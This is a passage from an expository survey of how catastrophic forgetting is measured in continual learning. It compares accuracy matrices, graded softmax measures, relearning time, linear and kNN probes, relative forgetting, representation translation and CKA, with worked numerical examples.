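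The correction is probably too small. If an unchanged model takes the same test twice and scores 80% each time, the know-or-guess assumption implies that it knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses at the other 26.7%. It will guess right the first time and wrong the second on 26.7% × 1/4 × 3/4 = 5% of the items. The formula multiplies the 6.7% guessed right the first time by the 20% error rate over all items, so it subtracts only 1.3% and leaves 3.7% of apparent forgetting. That error rate is too low because the items a model had to guess at before are more likely than the rest to need guessing again. Testing the original model twice would give a direct baseline.

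Harmon and colleagues also calculate a ceiling on forgetting, which is the share of items the model really knew beforehand. In the example, this is 73.3%.

They applied the method to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. Their main findings were:

- Further training on code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting across most subjects and brought few gains elsewhere.
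- Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, also caused low to moderate forgetting. The losses were largest in the groups they call culture and knowledge, while mathematics improved.
- Training a base model to reason step by step caused about as much forgetting as instruction tuning but brought larger gains, mainly in mathematics and logic.
- When the model had already been instruction-tuned, reasoning training on a small dataset changed little in either direction. With large datasets the results were mixed, and models trained narrowly on code forgot the most.

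Larger models generally forgot less. Averaging the weights of the original and the retrained model, which other researchers had proposed as a remedy, did not reliably help.

For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, the drop in overall accuracy suggested little forgetting, but the count of items that went from right to wrong showed a moderate amount. Some of these losses were failures to answer in the required form rather than lost facts. Certain code-trained models buried the answer in a program, or gave a number when the question asked for the letter of an option.

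### Accuracy has a floor

Once a network gets every image of a class wrong, its accuracy on that class cannot fall any further. Two networks can therefore both score 0% even if one comes much closer to the right answers than the other.

Anwar, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *The Gentle Collapse*, propose six measures based on the softmax output, the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. They illustrate the problem with two networks that classify an image from the first of four classes. Network A gives the classes probabilities of 0.48, 0.49, 0.02 and 0.01, and network B gives them 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.15. Both networks choose the wrong class. In the table, p is the probability of the true class, r is its rank (1 for the most probable class) and C is the number of classes. The last two columns apply the formulas to this example.

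| Measure | Formula for one image | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion margin | 1 + p − highest probability | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| True-label rank | 1 − (r − 1)/(C − 1) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Log rank | 1 − ln r / ln C | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reciprocal rank | (C − r)/[(C − 1)r] | 0.33 | 0 |
| True-label confidence | p | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Normalised KL | 1 − min(−ln p, ln C)/ln C | 0.47 | 0 |

All six scores range from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and each is averaged over the test images. Computing them requires no extra training or testing.

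Anwar and colleagues tried these measures on CIFAR-100 split into five tasks of 20 classes, with a network that retrained on some stored old images. They recorded each class after every pass through the data and found 31 cases in which its accuracy was 0%. In the middle half of these cases, the confusion margin ranged from 0.32 to 0.50, and the highest value was 0.85. True-label rank had a median of 0.65. But true-label confidence was between 0.00 and 0.01 in the middle half, and normalised KL between 0.02 and 0.04, so those two measures varied little more than accuracy did.

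The spread in the other measures less clearly reflects remaining knowledge. When p is close to zero, the confusion margin is almost exactly 1 minus the highest probability, so a margin between 0.32 and 0.50 mostly reflects how confident the network was in its wrong answer. The rank also counts classes the network hasn't trained on yet. If the network has trained on 40 of the 100 classes and gives the other 60 very low probabilities, a true class that comes last among the 40 still scores 1 − 39/99 = 0.61. Counting only the classes learned so far would avoid this.

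The graded measures were more clearly useful for deciding which old images to train on again. Anwar and colleagues chose images according to each class's trend over the last three passes through the data. Final accuracy was 41.07% when they tracked the trend in log rank and 34.79% when they tracked accuracy, but the ordinary training loss did just as well as log rank, at 41.14%. The advantage seems to come from using a measure that changes gradually, as the loss already does.

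### Relearning can give a different ranking

Another way to find traces of a lost skill is to teach it again and see how long that takes. Psychologists call the time saved "relearning" and performance without further practice "retention". The scores built from the accuracy matrix measure only retention.

Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, measured both. Their networks learned to tell handwritten ones from twos, then threes from fours, and then repeated both tasks. Each phase lasted until the network had kept a running accuracy of 90% for five steps in a row. They compared four optimisers, the rules that convert errors into weight changes, with 500 seeds for each. The simplest is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and the other three, Momentum, RMSProp and Adam, refine it.

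| Optimiser | Rank on retention | Rank on relearning | Steps to learn the first task | Steps to relearn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSProp | 1 | 2 | 60 | 49 |
| SGD | 2 | 1 | 106 | 52 |
| Momentum | 3 (tied) | 3 | 136 | 155 |
| Adam | 3 (tied) | 4 | 83 | 136 |

RMSProp kept the most accuracy, but SGD scored best on relearning because it needed only about half as many steps the second time. Networks trained with momentum or Adam took longer to relearn the task than to learn it.

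The relearning score compares the second learning time with the first, so a method that learns slowly at first has more room to improve. RMSProp relearned the task in slightly fewer steps than SGD but ranked lower, only because it had learned the task so quickly the first time. Papers should report the numbers of steps along with the ratio.

Relearning time can also distinguish between methods when accuracy is too low to do so. On a similar test with pictures of clothing, retention was below 0.001 for all four optimisers, but the time needed to relearn the first task ranged from 76 steps for SGD to 205 for momentum.

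Ashley and colleagues recommend reporting retention and relearning together. Their networks had a single hidden layer of 100 units, so the ranking of optimisers may not hold for modern networks. But in modern networks too, two reasonable definitions of forgetting can lead to different conclusions about which method is best. Measuring relearning takes extra training, ideally on a copy of the network so that the original is unchanged.

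### Familiar tests can hide a loss of robustness

Test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so a network can keep its accuracy on them and still lose the ability to classify images that are slightly different.

In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) found this in Pi0, a pretrained model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They trained it on four sequences of ten simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Half of each training batch came from stored recordings of earlier tasks. Their forgetting score is the average drop in success rate between learning a task and each later checkpoint, so a positive score means forgetting.

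Under the original conditions, the forgetting score was between −0.036 and 0.026 on the four sequences, which is close to no forgetting. The average scores rose to 0.40, 0.48, 0.42 and 0.16 when the same checkpoints were tested on the same tasks with changes to the background, the lighting, the camera angle, the layout of the objects, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction or the sensor noise. Success on a task often fell to about zero after the model had learned one or two more tasks.

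The forgetting score of 0.16 was low because the model had little success to lose, so it probably doesn't show better retention. It comes from the hardest sequence, where most of the later success rates were zero. The changed conditions had already reduced success when each task was new, and the forgetting score measures only what the model lost after that.

Retraining probably preserved the skill only under the original conditions because all the stored recordings came from those conditions. The study covers one model, one way of reusing old data and one seed, so it can't show how common the problem is. Researchers can check another model with the existing formulas by measuring a second accuracy matrix under changed conditions.

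### The wrong answers on offer matter too

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Many systems represent each entity and relation by a vector, called an embedding, and answer a question like "Paris is the capital of what?" by ranking all the candidate entities. The usual score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over the questions of 1 divided by the right answer's rank, so a right answer in second place counts as 1/2. As the graph grows, the system has to learn embeddings for new entities without spoiling the old ones.

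Researchers normally tested old questions by letting the model choose only among the entities that existed when the facts were added. *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Pons, Escolano and colleagues, 2026) points out that a working system has to choose among all current entities. If Italy joins the graph after France, its embedding may land closer than France's to the model's predicted answer for Paris, even if nothing about Paris or France has changed.

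They retested published methods with the full list of candidates. The effect was large on the ENTITY dataset, which grows from 2,909 entities to 14,541 over five stages. The table gives the final ENTITY scores for three of the methods and for retraining from scratch on all the data.

| Method | Old candidates only | All current entities |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on everything | 0.237 | 0.211 |
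| ETT-CKGE | 0.259 | 0.200 |
| incDE | 0.253 | 0.186 |
| FastKGE | 0.239 | 0.179 |

Five of the seven specialised methods beat full retraining with the old candidates, but none did when all the entities were candidates. The correction lowered some scores by about a quarter but made almost no difference on datasets that gained few new entities.

FastKGE shows most clearly what the old test missed. It freezes the old embeddings, so its score on the first stage's questions was 0.332 both before and after the later training, which looks like perfect retention. Its final score on the same questions was 0.179 when all the entities were candidates.

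Whether that counts as forgetting depends partly on the definition. As in task-agnostic image tests, a longer list of wrong answers makes any question harder, and full retraining also lost 11% of its overall score under the new test. Reporting both scores separates the causes, because a drop with the old candidates comes from changes to the old embeddings and any further drop comes from the new candidates.

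Pons and colleagues also propose their own forgetting score. For each training stage, it divides the drop in score by the score just after learning and by the number of later stages. It then weights each stage by its number of test questions. FastKGE's score on the first stage fell from 0.332 to 0.179, a drop of 46%, or 11.5% for each of the four later stages.

In their comparison of ten types of embedding, all trained on ENTITY without protection against forgetting, a poor learner got a good forgetting score. TransR had the least forgetting by this measure (2.8%, against 19.2% for RotatE), but it also had the lowest scores on newly added facts. Its final overall score was 0.188, compared with 0.295 for RotatE.

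### Can forgetting be defined without accuracy?

Sanati and colleagues propose a definition of forgetting that does not use task accuracy. A learner's predictions reflect what it has learned so far, so training it on examples labelled with those predictions gives it no new information and, on average, should not change its predictions. If they do change, the learning rule must have lost some of what the learner had learned.

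Suppose a learner's record of a coin, including its starting assumptions, amounts to six heads and four tails, so it predicts heads with probability 0.6. It then simulates one more flip, and its prediction becomes 7/11 if the flip is heads or 6/11 if it is tails. It gives heads a 60% chance, so the average new prediction is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6, the same as before. But if the learner can store its prediction only to the nearest tenth, the two new predictions become 0.6 and 0.5. With the same weights, these average 0.56, so the prediction has drifted without any new data.

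The first learner follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities given new evidence. Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian learners never forget in this sense, even though their predictions change when real data arrive. Ordinary neural network training does not have this property, and they do not know whether any useful learning rule other than Bayes' rule does.

To measure the "propensity to forget" of a neural classifier, they:

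1. record the network's predicted probabilities on a set of held-out inputs;
2. make many copies of the network;
3. train each copy for k steps on other held-out inputs, with labels drawn at random from that copy's own predictions;
4. average the predictions of all the copies;
5. calculate how far this average is from the original predictions, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).

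The result is zero if the average matches the original. The method needs no old test sets or boundaries between tasks, so it can also detect forgetting while a network trains on a single unchanging dataset. In experiments, measured forgetting rose sharply when the task changed but was above zero throughout. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks, which are designed for images, forgot more than simpler models but were more accurate, so more forgetting did not always mean a worse network.

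The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. The published settings use 1,000 copies and 40 training steps per copy, or 40,000 steps for a single measurement. The small test classifier, with ten hidden units and 100 examples per task, learns a task in only 120 steps, so measuring its forgetting once takes more than 300 times as many steps as learning the task. Using fewer copies would take less computing but add sampling error, and even a few dozen copies of a large language model would still need a lot of it.

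The number is also harder to interpret than a drop in accuracy. It depends on k and on the chosen measure of difference, and its absolute size can't be compared across different kinds of problem. It describes how the learning rule tends to change the network's predictions, so a user can't learn from it whether the network still recognises cats. A network that never changes gets a perfect score of zero, so this measure too has to be read alongside a measure of how much the network has learned.

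## Does a fall in accuracy mean that the representation has lost the information?

Most of the scores described so far use the network's own head, which can fail even when the encoder still separates the old classes perfectly. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a thought experiment in which further training only reorders the numbers in each representation.

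Suppose the encoder turns every cat photograph into the vector (3, 1) and every dog photograph into (1, 3). The head takes the first number as the score for "cat" and the second as the score for "dog". If the two numbers in every vector swap places, the head labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat. Output accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, but the vectors are as easy to tell apart as before, and a new head trained on them would label every image correctly.

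Davari and colleagues therefore measure forgetting with a linear probe. After each task they freeze the encoder, train a new linear layer on the old task's training images, and record its accuracy on the test images. If a(k,j) stands for the accuracy of this probe, then

representation forgetting of task j after task k = a(j,j) − a(k,j)

The experimenters have to fit a new probe at every checkpoint, because a probe kept from before the swap would fail just as the old head does. Refitting requires labelled images from the old task, so the result is the accuracy that someone with those images could restore, which may be far above what the network achieves without them.

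### How much does plain fine-tuning lose?

In one experiment, Davari and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and then fine-tuned it on three much smaller datasets in turn, of indoor scenes, birds and flowers, with no protection against forgetting. The network's output accuracy on ImageNet fell steeply, but the accuracy of the linear probe fell much less.

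The table gives exact figures for a larger network that trained on ImageNet and then on one other dataset. Its output accuracy on ImageNet was 71.6% before it trained on the second dataset. The table compares fine-tuning with Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a method that trains the network to keep its old outputs while it learns the new task.

| Second dataset | Method | Output accuracy on ImageNet | Linear probe on ImageNet |
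|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Fine-tuning | 50.9% | 64.5% |
| Birds | LwF | 63.6% | 67.2% |
| Scenes | Fine-tuning | 53.6% | 66.4% |
| Scenes | LwF | 65.3% | 68.0% |

After training on birds, LwF is 12.7 points ahead of fine-tuning in output accuracy but only 2.7 points ahead on the probe.

The gap was wider on Split CIFAR-100 with ten tasks of ten classes. A fine-tuned network's accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% just after learning it to 20.8% after all ten tasks, but a linear probe still reached 64.8%. Averaged over all the tasks, final output accuracy was 35.5% and probe accuracy was 70.8%. Making the network four times as wide raised the probe's final accuracy on the first task to 70.5% but hardly changed the output accuracy (21.2%), which alone would have suggested that width does not help.

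For their longest sequence, they divided a low-resolution version of ImageNet into 200 tasks of five classes each. By the later stages, fine-tuning had caught up with LwF in probe accuracy on the first task. Fine-tuning with SupCon, a training rule that pulls images of the same class together in the representation, did better than a method that stored five old images per class and kept retraining on them.

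Davari and colleagues conclude that in many commonly studied cases, representations under fine-tuning undergo "minimal forgetting, without losing critical task information". They also show a simple way to use the information that remains. After SupCon training on Split CIFAR-100, they averaged the representations of five images per class and gave each test image the label of the class with the nearest average. This method scored 48.0% on the first task, compared with 20.8% for the ordinary fine-tuned network with its own head.

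### Measuring the loss against the gain

A linear probe can do well on classes the encoder was never trained on, because edges, textures and shapes are useful for recognising most things. So part of the 64.8% on Split CIFAR-100 probably doesn't depend on the network having been trained on the first task.

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, therefore divide the loss by what the network gained from the task. After n further tasks,

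relative forgetting of task j = [a(j,j) − a(j+n,j)] / [a(j,j) − a(j−1,j)]

For the first task, the accuracy before training, a(j−1,j), comes from an untrained network with random weights.

The table applies the formula to invented accuracies on a task with five classes, where guessing scores 20%.

| | Before the task | Just after | Long after | Loss | Gain | Relative forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
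| Output accuracy | 20 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 1.0 |
| Probe accuracy | 60 | 80 | 62 | 18 | 20 | 0.9 |

Training on the task raised the probe's accuracy by only 20 points, and 18 of those have since been lost. The representation therefore seems to have lost most of what it gained from the task, even though the probe's accuracy fell by less than a third as many points as the output's.

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues found this pattern on Split MiniImageNet, which has 20 tasks of five classes each. They fine-tuned a network on 19 tasks in turn, kept the last one for a separate test, and repeated the experiment with five random assignments of classes to tasks. On the sixth task, the output lost more points than the probe, but both lost nearly everything they had gained. On later tasks, the representation lost at least as large a share of its gain as the output did. On the first few tasks, however,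 the probe's relative forgetting levelled off clearly below 1.

The same trends appeared on Split CIFAR-100, and again when a kNN probe replaced the linear probe. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reproduces the main observation on CIFAR-100 with five runs. Probe accuracy on the fifth task soon fell back to its level before training on that task. The same happened on training images that the network had strongly memorised.

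Relative forgetting becomes unreliable when the gain is small. Suppose each of the three accuracies has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. In the invented case, where the probe gained 20 points, the error in the relative forgetting of 0.9 is about 0.07. With a gain of only 4 points, the error would be about 0.34. Papers that report relative forgetting should therefore report the gain too. The score can exceed 1 if later training leaves the probe less accurate than it was before the task.

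### Training the same sequence without one task

The low relative forgetting on the first few tasks could mean that the network remembered them, or that later tasks taught it the same features again. To investigate, Hess, Verwimp and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with task j left out. They then fitted a linear probe for task j to both networks and subtracted:

exclusion difference = probe accuracy with task j in the sequence − probe accuracy without it

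The second network cannot have retained anything from task j, so a positive difference would be a sign of knowledge that the other tasks do not supply.

On each of the first nine tasks, the full network was ahead by between 12 and 23 points just after training on that task, but by only 0.1 to 2.3 points at the end of the sequence. Its average lead fell from 15.4 points to 1.0. On the first task, where relative forgetting had looked mildest, the lead fell from 23.4 points to 0.1.

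By the end, it hardly mattered whether the network had ever trained on the task. All nine final differences are positive, which may indicate a small lasting trace of that training, but most are no larger than about one and a half standard errors. The differences are also not independent, because they come from the same full-sequence runs.

The exclusion test cannot show whether a network kept a feature or lost it and learned it again. If the first task teaches the network to detect fur and the tenth task would have done so anyway, the final difference is zero whether or not the network kept its fur detector between those tasks. The test shows only that little knowledge specific to the task survived.

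*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) measured how much of each class's average representation lay in the directions that separate the classes currently in training. For old classes, this component fell to nearly zero soon after the network moved to a new task, if it trained on no stored images. The component was also nearly zero for classes from future tasks. But some information about the old classes remained in other directions, where a probe can still use it.

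### Would the lost features have been useful?

If the network loses only details that matter for one old task, the loss may be harmless to anyone who wants a good general encoder. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues tested this on the task they had kept out of training. They saved a copy of the encoder after each of the 19 tasks, joined the representations from all the copies into one long vector, and trained a linear probe on it. This ensemble learns exactly as the fine-tuned network does, but later training cannot overwrite the saved copies.

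Fine-tuning a single network on 19 tasks raised probe accuracy on the unseen task 24.9 points above that of an untrained network. The ensemble raised it by 36.5 points. Much of the improvement came from the first task, which the two share. After that task, the ensemble improved almost three times as much as the single network.

A probe might do better on the ensemble only because the ensemble's vector is 19 times as long. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues therefore compressed the vector to the original length, keeping the directions in which it varied most. The ensemble did slightly worse with the compressed vector but still clearly better than fine-tuning, so features that the network had lost would have helped it with new classes too.

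LwF came between the two, with a rise of 32.1 points, and the exclusion test showed that it kept some knowledge specific to the old task. LwF had seemed only slightly better than fine-tuning on Davari and colleagues' probes, but a few points of probe accuracy can be a large part of the accuracy that a network could lose.

The ensemble is also a better standard of comparison than a network trained on all the data at once. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) divided CIFAR-100 and a 100-class version of ImageNet at random into four parts, so that every part contained the same kinds of images. The ensemble did better than ordinary sequential training, but a network trained at each stage on all the data received so far did better still, even though the ensemble had kept everything it had learned. They attribute the difference to seeing the data together,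 which helps a network find features that work across all of it. If they are right, part of the usual gap between sequential and joint training comes from not seeing the data together, rather than from forgetting.

### Can the old features be translated back?

A more direct way to look for hidden information is to try to rebuild the old representation from the new one. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, do this with a linear translation:

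old representation ≈ W × new representation + b

They choose the matrix W and the vector b to minimise the average squared error on the old task's training images, then apply the translation to that task's test images. A probe trained on the old representation and never refitted can then show how much usable information the translation recovers. In the example with the swapped numbers, W would swap them back and recovery would be perfect.

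The experiments split CIFAR-10 into two tasks, 40 classes of Tiny-ImageNet into two tasks, and all 200 of its classes into ten tasks. Translation restored most of the probe accuracy that later training had removed. In the two-task experiments, recovery was incomplete for every method except LwF. Over ten tasks, translation recovered less and less as training continued, for fine-tuning and for two of the protective methods, elastic weight consolidation and DER++. With LwF, accuracy after translation stayed nearly constant.

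Filus and colleagues also looked at individual concepts rather than whole tasks. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each representation as a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are active at a time. Each number tends to respond to a recurring visual pattern, such as penguins or brown furry objects, and they treat it as a stand-in for a concept. Many concepts that seemed to vanish after training on the next task became active again after translation. For the rest, they trained a classifier to predict from the new representation which images had originally activated the concept.

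They found no concept that was completely lost. However, they count a concept as lost only if translation does not restore it and the classifier's F1 score is exactly zero, which means it never correctly identifies an image with that concept. One correct identification would keep a concept out of this category, even if the classifier made hundreds of errors. The classifiers' widely varying scores are more informative, and they suggest that many concepts had partly degraded.

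A more flexible, three-layer translator did no better than the linear one. This suggests that the missing part had not just been changed in a slightly nonlinear way, though a larger translator might recover more.

These results don't settle the argument about relative forgetting, because all the encoders compared had been trained on the old task. A useful control would be an encoder that was never trained on it. If that encoder's representation could be translated into the old representation almost as well, the recovered information would be mostly general knowledge about images.

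*Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (Kim, Kim and Sohn, 2025) uses a similar translation to develop a theory. Its "representation discrepancy" is the largest distance between the old representation of any image in the task and the translated new one, under the linear translation that minimises this distance. The paper derives an upper limit on the discrepancy that grows as the network learns more tasks and then levels off. The limit levels off sooner in layers near the output and later in wide networks, which fits the benefit of width that Davari and colleagues saw with probes.

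If the discrepancy is near zero, a linear probe can do about as well on the new representation as on the old one. A large discrepancy can occur even when no useful information has been lost, because the encoder may have dropped details unrelated to the labels, or the translation may fit badly on one unusual image.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe what separates recoverable from unrecoverable changes. They treat each feature, such as "yellow", as an arrow in the space of representations. Its direction and length show how the network encodes the feature. They then calculate the feature's "allocated capacity", a measure of how free it is from overlap with other features:

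capacity of feature i = (vᵢ·vᵢ)² / [(vᵢ·v₁)² + (vᵢ·v₂)² + …]

Here vᵢ is the arrow for feature i, · is the dot product, and the sum covers all features, including i. With two features of length 1, capacity is 1 if the arrows are at right angles, 0.8 if they are 60 degrees apart and 0.5 if they coincide. Reordering the numbers in the representation turns all the arrows together, so no capacity changes and a new head recovers everything. If training pushes one arrow towards another, or shrinks an arrow that overlaps with others, capacity falls and later layers cannot restore it.

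### Facts that a network cannot learn again from other data

Old knowledge is hard to separate from new in image experiments because most pictures share features. Invented facts avoid this problem, since nobody can work out one fictitious person's home town from the biographies of others.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, until it could recall all the facts. They then trained it on new people whose answers overlapped with those in set B but not with those in set A. The model's recall of set A collapsed, partly returned while training continued on the new people alone, and then slowly declined. The model had no further training on set A, so the facts that came back must have remained in it through the collapse.

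A simplified model of memory offers an explanation. Early in training on the new facts, the representations of all facts, old and new, shift in the same direction, because the inputs share a common structure and the new answers lie in one part of the vocabulary. This shift favors the new kind of answer and hides the old ones, but it leaves the differences between the old facts mostly intact. Even when accuracy was lowest, the correct answer for most facts in set A still ranked first among the answers in its half of the vocabulary.

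The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales each representation to a fixed length, so a large shared shift shrinks the part that identifies a particular fact. At first this reduces the error on the new facts, because their individual parts point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, and training reverses it. The simplified model without normalisation never recovered the old facts.

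Smaller changes to individual facts built up throughout, which explains the later decline. The outcome also depended on the new data. When the new people's answers overlapped with both old sets, recall of both declined steadily, without the collapse and recovery. So output accuracy can fall because some knowledge is hidden, because some is lost, or both, and the mixture can change during a single training run.

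### Which disagreements are about facts, and which about the denominator?

Davari et al. and Hess, Verwimp et al. agree that probe accuracy falls by fewer points than output accuracy. They disagree about whether the fall in probe accuracy is small, mostly because they differ on whether to divide it by the accuracy gained from training on the task. The absolute drop is useful to someone who has old labelled images and wants to know how much accuracy a new head would restore, while relative forgetting is useful to someone who wants to know how much of the benefit of training on the task remains.

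In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) fine-tuned a network on ten tasks from CIFAR-100. Output accuracy on the first task fell from 0.548 to zero, while linear probe accuracy fell from 0.616 to 0.468. They divide 0.468 by 0.616, report that 76% remains, and conclude that the main problem is access to the knowledge rather than its loss.

That percentage assumes a starting score of zero. The paper doesn't report the probe's score before the network learned the task, so the table uses several possible values.

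| Assumed probe accuracy before the task | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24% |
| 0.10 (guessing among ten classes) | 29% |
| 0.30 | 47% |
| 0.45 | 89% |

The same two measurements are compatible with losing a quarter of the gain or nearly all of it.

Two other features of the study weaken its conclusion. An output accuracy of exactly zero probably means that the head could choose among all the classes, while the probe chose among only ten. If so, part of the gap between them comes from the probe's easier task. Trivedi and Melwani also present a "classifier reset" as further evidence, but it is another linear probe, since it freezes the encoder and trains a new linear layer on the first task. It reached 0.415, compared with 0.468 for the original probe, which mainly suggests that the result depends on how one trains the probe.

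Some disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same denominator. In the ImageNet experiment by Davari and colleagues, forgetting looks mild on either measure. Fine-tuning on birds lowered the probe's accuracy from 71.6% to 64.5%, assuming its accuracy just after ImageNet training was about the same as the network's own. Even if a probe on an untrained network scored 10%, relative forgetting would be only 0.12. On Split MiniImageNet, relative forgetting was near 1 for most tasks. The results probably differ because a network learns far more from ImageNet than training on one small set of bird photographs can overwrite, whereas Split MiniImageNet has many tasks of equal size.

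Results for pretrained networks conflict more directly. Lanzillotta and colleagues found almost no loss of probe accuracy in pretrained networks, even when they replayed very few old images. But Hess, Verwimp and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and found that its general features disappeared quickly during training on Split MiniImageNet. The studies used different data and training settings, which a direct comparison would have to hold constant.

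Studies also disagree about how many old images a network needs to replay. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that small stores were enough to keep old classes linearly separable, although the head needed far more images to draw the boundaries in the right place. In the experiments by Hess, Jha and colleagues, networks that stored about 3% of the images did not reliably match the ensemble of saved encoders, while those that stored about 15% did. Part of the disagreement again comes from the standard of comparison. Lanzillotta and colleagues measure the absolute drop in probe accuracy, whereas Hess, Jha and colleagues compare the network with the ensemble, which it can match only by keeping every useful feature.

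### Why similarity indices cannot settle the dispute

Researchers also compare old and new representations directly, without training a probe. A common index for this is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y be two tables of representations for the same images, with one row per image and one column per feature, and subtract the mean from each column. In its usual linear form,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

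where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The index is 1 for identical representations and 0 for unrelated ones. Reordering or rotating the features doesn't change it, so it correctly gives 1 in the example with the swapped numbers.

CKA does not use the labels, however, and it is symmetric, so a change that damages the representation gets the same score as the reverse change, which repairs it.

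In this example, the task is to tell cats from dogs in four photographs: a cat indoors, a cat outdoors, a dog indoors and a dog outdoors. One feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and another is +1 indoors and −1 outdoors.

| Change in the representation | CKA | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Has both features, loses the indoor/outdoor one | 0.71 | 100% → 100% |
| Has both features, loses the cat/dog one | 0.71 | 100% → 50% |
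| Has only the indoor/outdoor feature, gains the cat/dog one | 0.71 | 50% → 100% |

The changes are harmless, disastrous and helpful respectively, but CKA is the same for all three.

Davari and colleagues found the same problem in real networks, using CIFAR-10 split into two tasks. They fitted linear probes for the first task at different depths, before and after training on the second, and compared the results with CKA values from an earlier study of the same set-up. The table shows four blocks of layers from a ResNet and the last block of a VGG.

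| Block of layers | Probe before | Probe after | Change in points | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, block 1 | 68.2% | 69.5% | +1.3 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, block 3 | 77.6% | 76.5% | −1.1 | 0.78 |
| ResNet, block 4 | 80.1% | 79.0% | −1.1 | 0.31 |
| ResNet, block 5 | 85.8% | 80.1% | −5.7 | 0.22 |
| VGG, block 3 | 81.5% | 75.5% | −6.1 | 0.66 |

Blocks 3 and 4 of the ResNet lost the same amount of probe accuracy, although CKA was 0.78 for block 3 and 0.31 for block 4. The last block of the VGG lost over five times as much probe accuracy as block 4 of the ResNet, even though its CKA was more than twice as high.

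## How does a k-nearest-neighbour probe work, and why is it used?

A linear probe can distinguish harmful changes in the representation from harmless ones, which a similarity index cannot do, but it requires training a new probe at every checkpoint. A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) probe also uses labels but needs no training. It classifies a test image by a vote among the labelled images most similar to it.

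### The procedure

To fill one row of the accuracy matrix, the experimenters:

1. freeze the encoder as it stands after the latest task;
2. run every image in the reference set, usually the labelled training images, through the encoder and store each vector with its label;
3. divide each vector by its length, so that all of them have length 1;
4. encode and scale a test image in the same way, and take the dot product of its vector with every stored vector;
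5. keep the k reference images with the highest values;
6. give each of these a vote of weight exp(similarity / temperature) for its own label, and choose the label with the largest total;
7. repeat steps 4 to 6 for all the test images, and record the share of correct labels for each task.

The dot product in step 4 is called the cosine similarity. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. (The k in kNN is the number of neighbours and has nothing to do with the k in a(k,j).)

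After the next task, the whole procedure starts again. The stored vectors must be recomputed because the encoder has changed and may now give the same photograph a quite different vector.

Here is one vote with k = 5 and a temperature of 0.07. The last column shows each weight divided by the largest one, which doesn't affect the result.

| Neighbour | Similarity | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.82 | 1.00 |
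| Dog | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Dog | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Dog | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Cat | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The dogs would win a plain majority vote by three to two, but the cats win the weighted vote by 1.04 to 0.78. Nearly all of the cats' total comes from the closest image.

The temperature controls how quickly a neighbour's vote loses weight as its similarity falls. At a temperature of 0.07, the weight halves each time the similarity drops by about 0.05. At 0.1, the dogs would win this vote by 1.16 to 1.11. A very low temperature makes the result depend only on the nearest neighbour, and a very high one gives a plain majority vote.

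### Where the weighted vote comes from

Nearest-neighbour classification is older than deep learning, but the weighted version above comes from Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*. They trained networks without labels by treating each of the 1.28 million training images in ImageNet as its own class. Both the training and the probe use cosine similarity with a temperature of 0.07, and the probe uses k = 200.

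Earlier work had tested such networks with a linear classifier. Wu and colleagues saw no clear reason why features learned in one task should be linearly separable for a new task not anticipated during training. They argued that with kNN, training and testing depend on the same measure of distance between images.

*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020), which introduced SimSiam, cites Wu and colleagues' paper and uses kNN accuracy to monitor training on CIFAR-10. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, in which a network learns to match the outputs of a slowly changing average of its own earlier versions. The paper reports kNN accuracy alongside linear probe accuracy, as many later papers do. Madaan and colleagues then used the kNN probe on task sequences, citing Wu and colleagues' paper and the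 SimSiam paper for the set-up.

### Why use it to measure forgetting?

One reason is that a kNN probe works on any encoder, including self-supervised ones, which have no head to test.

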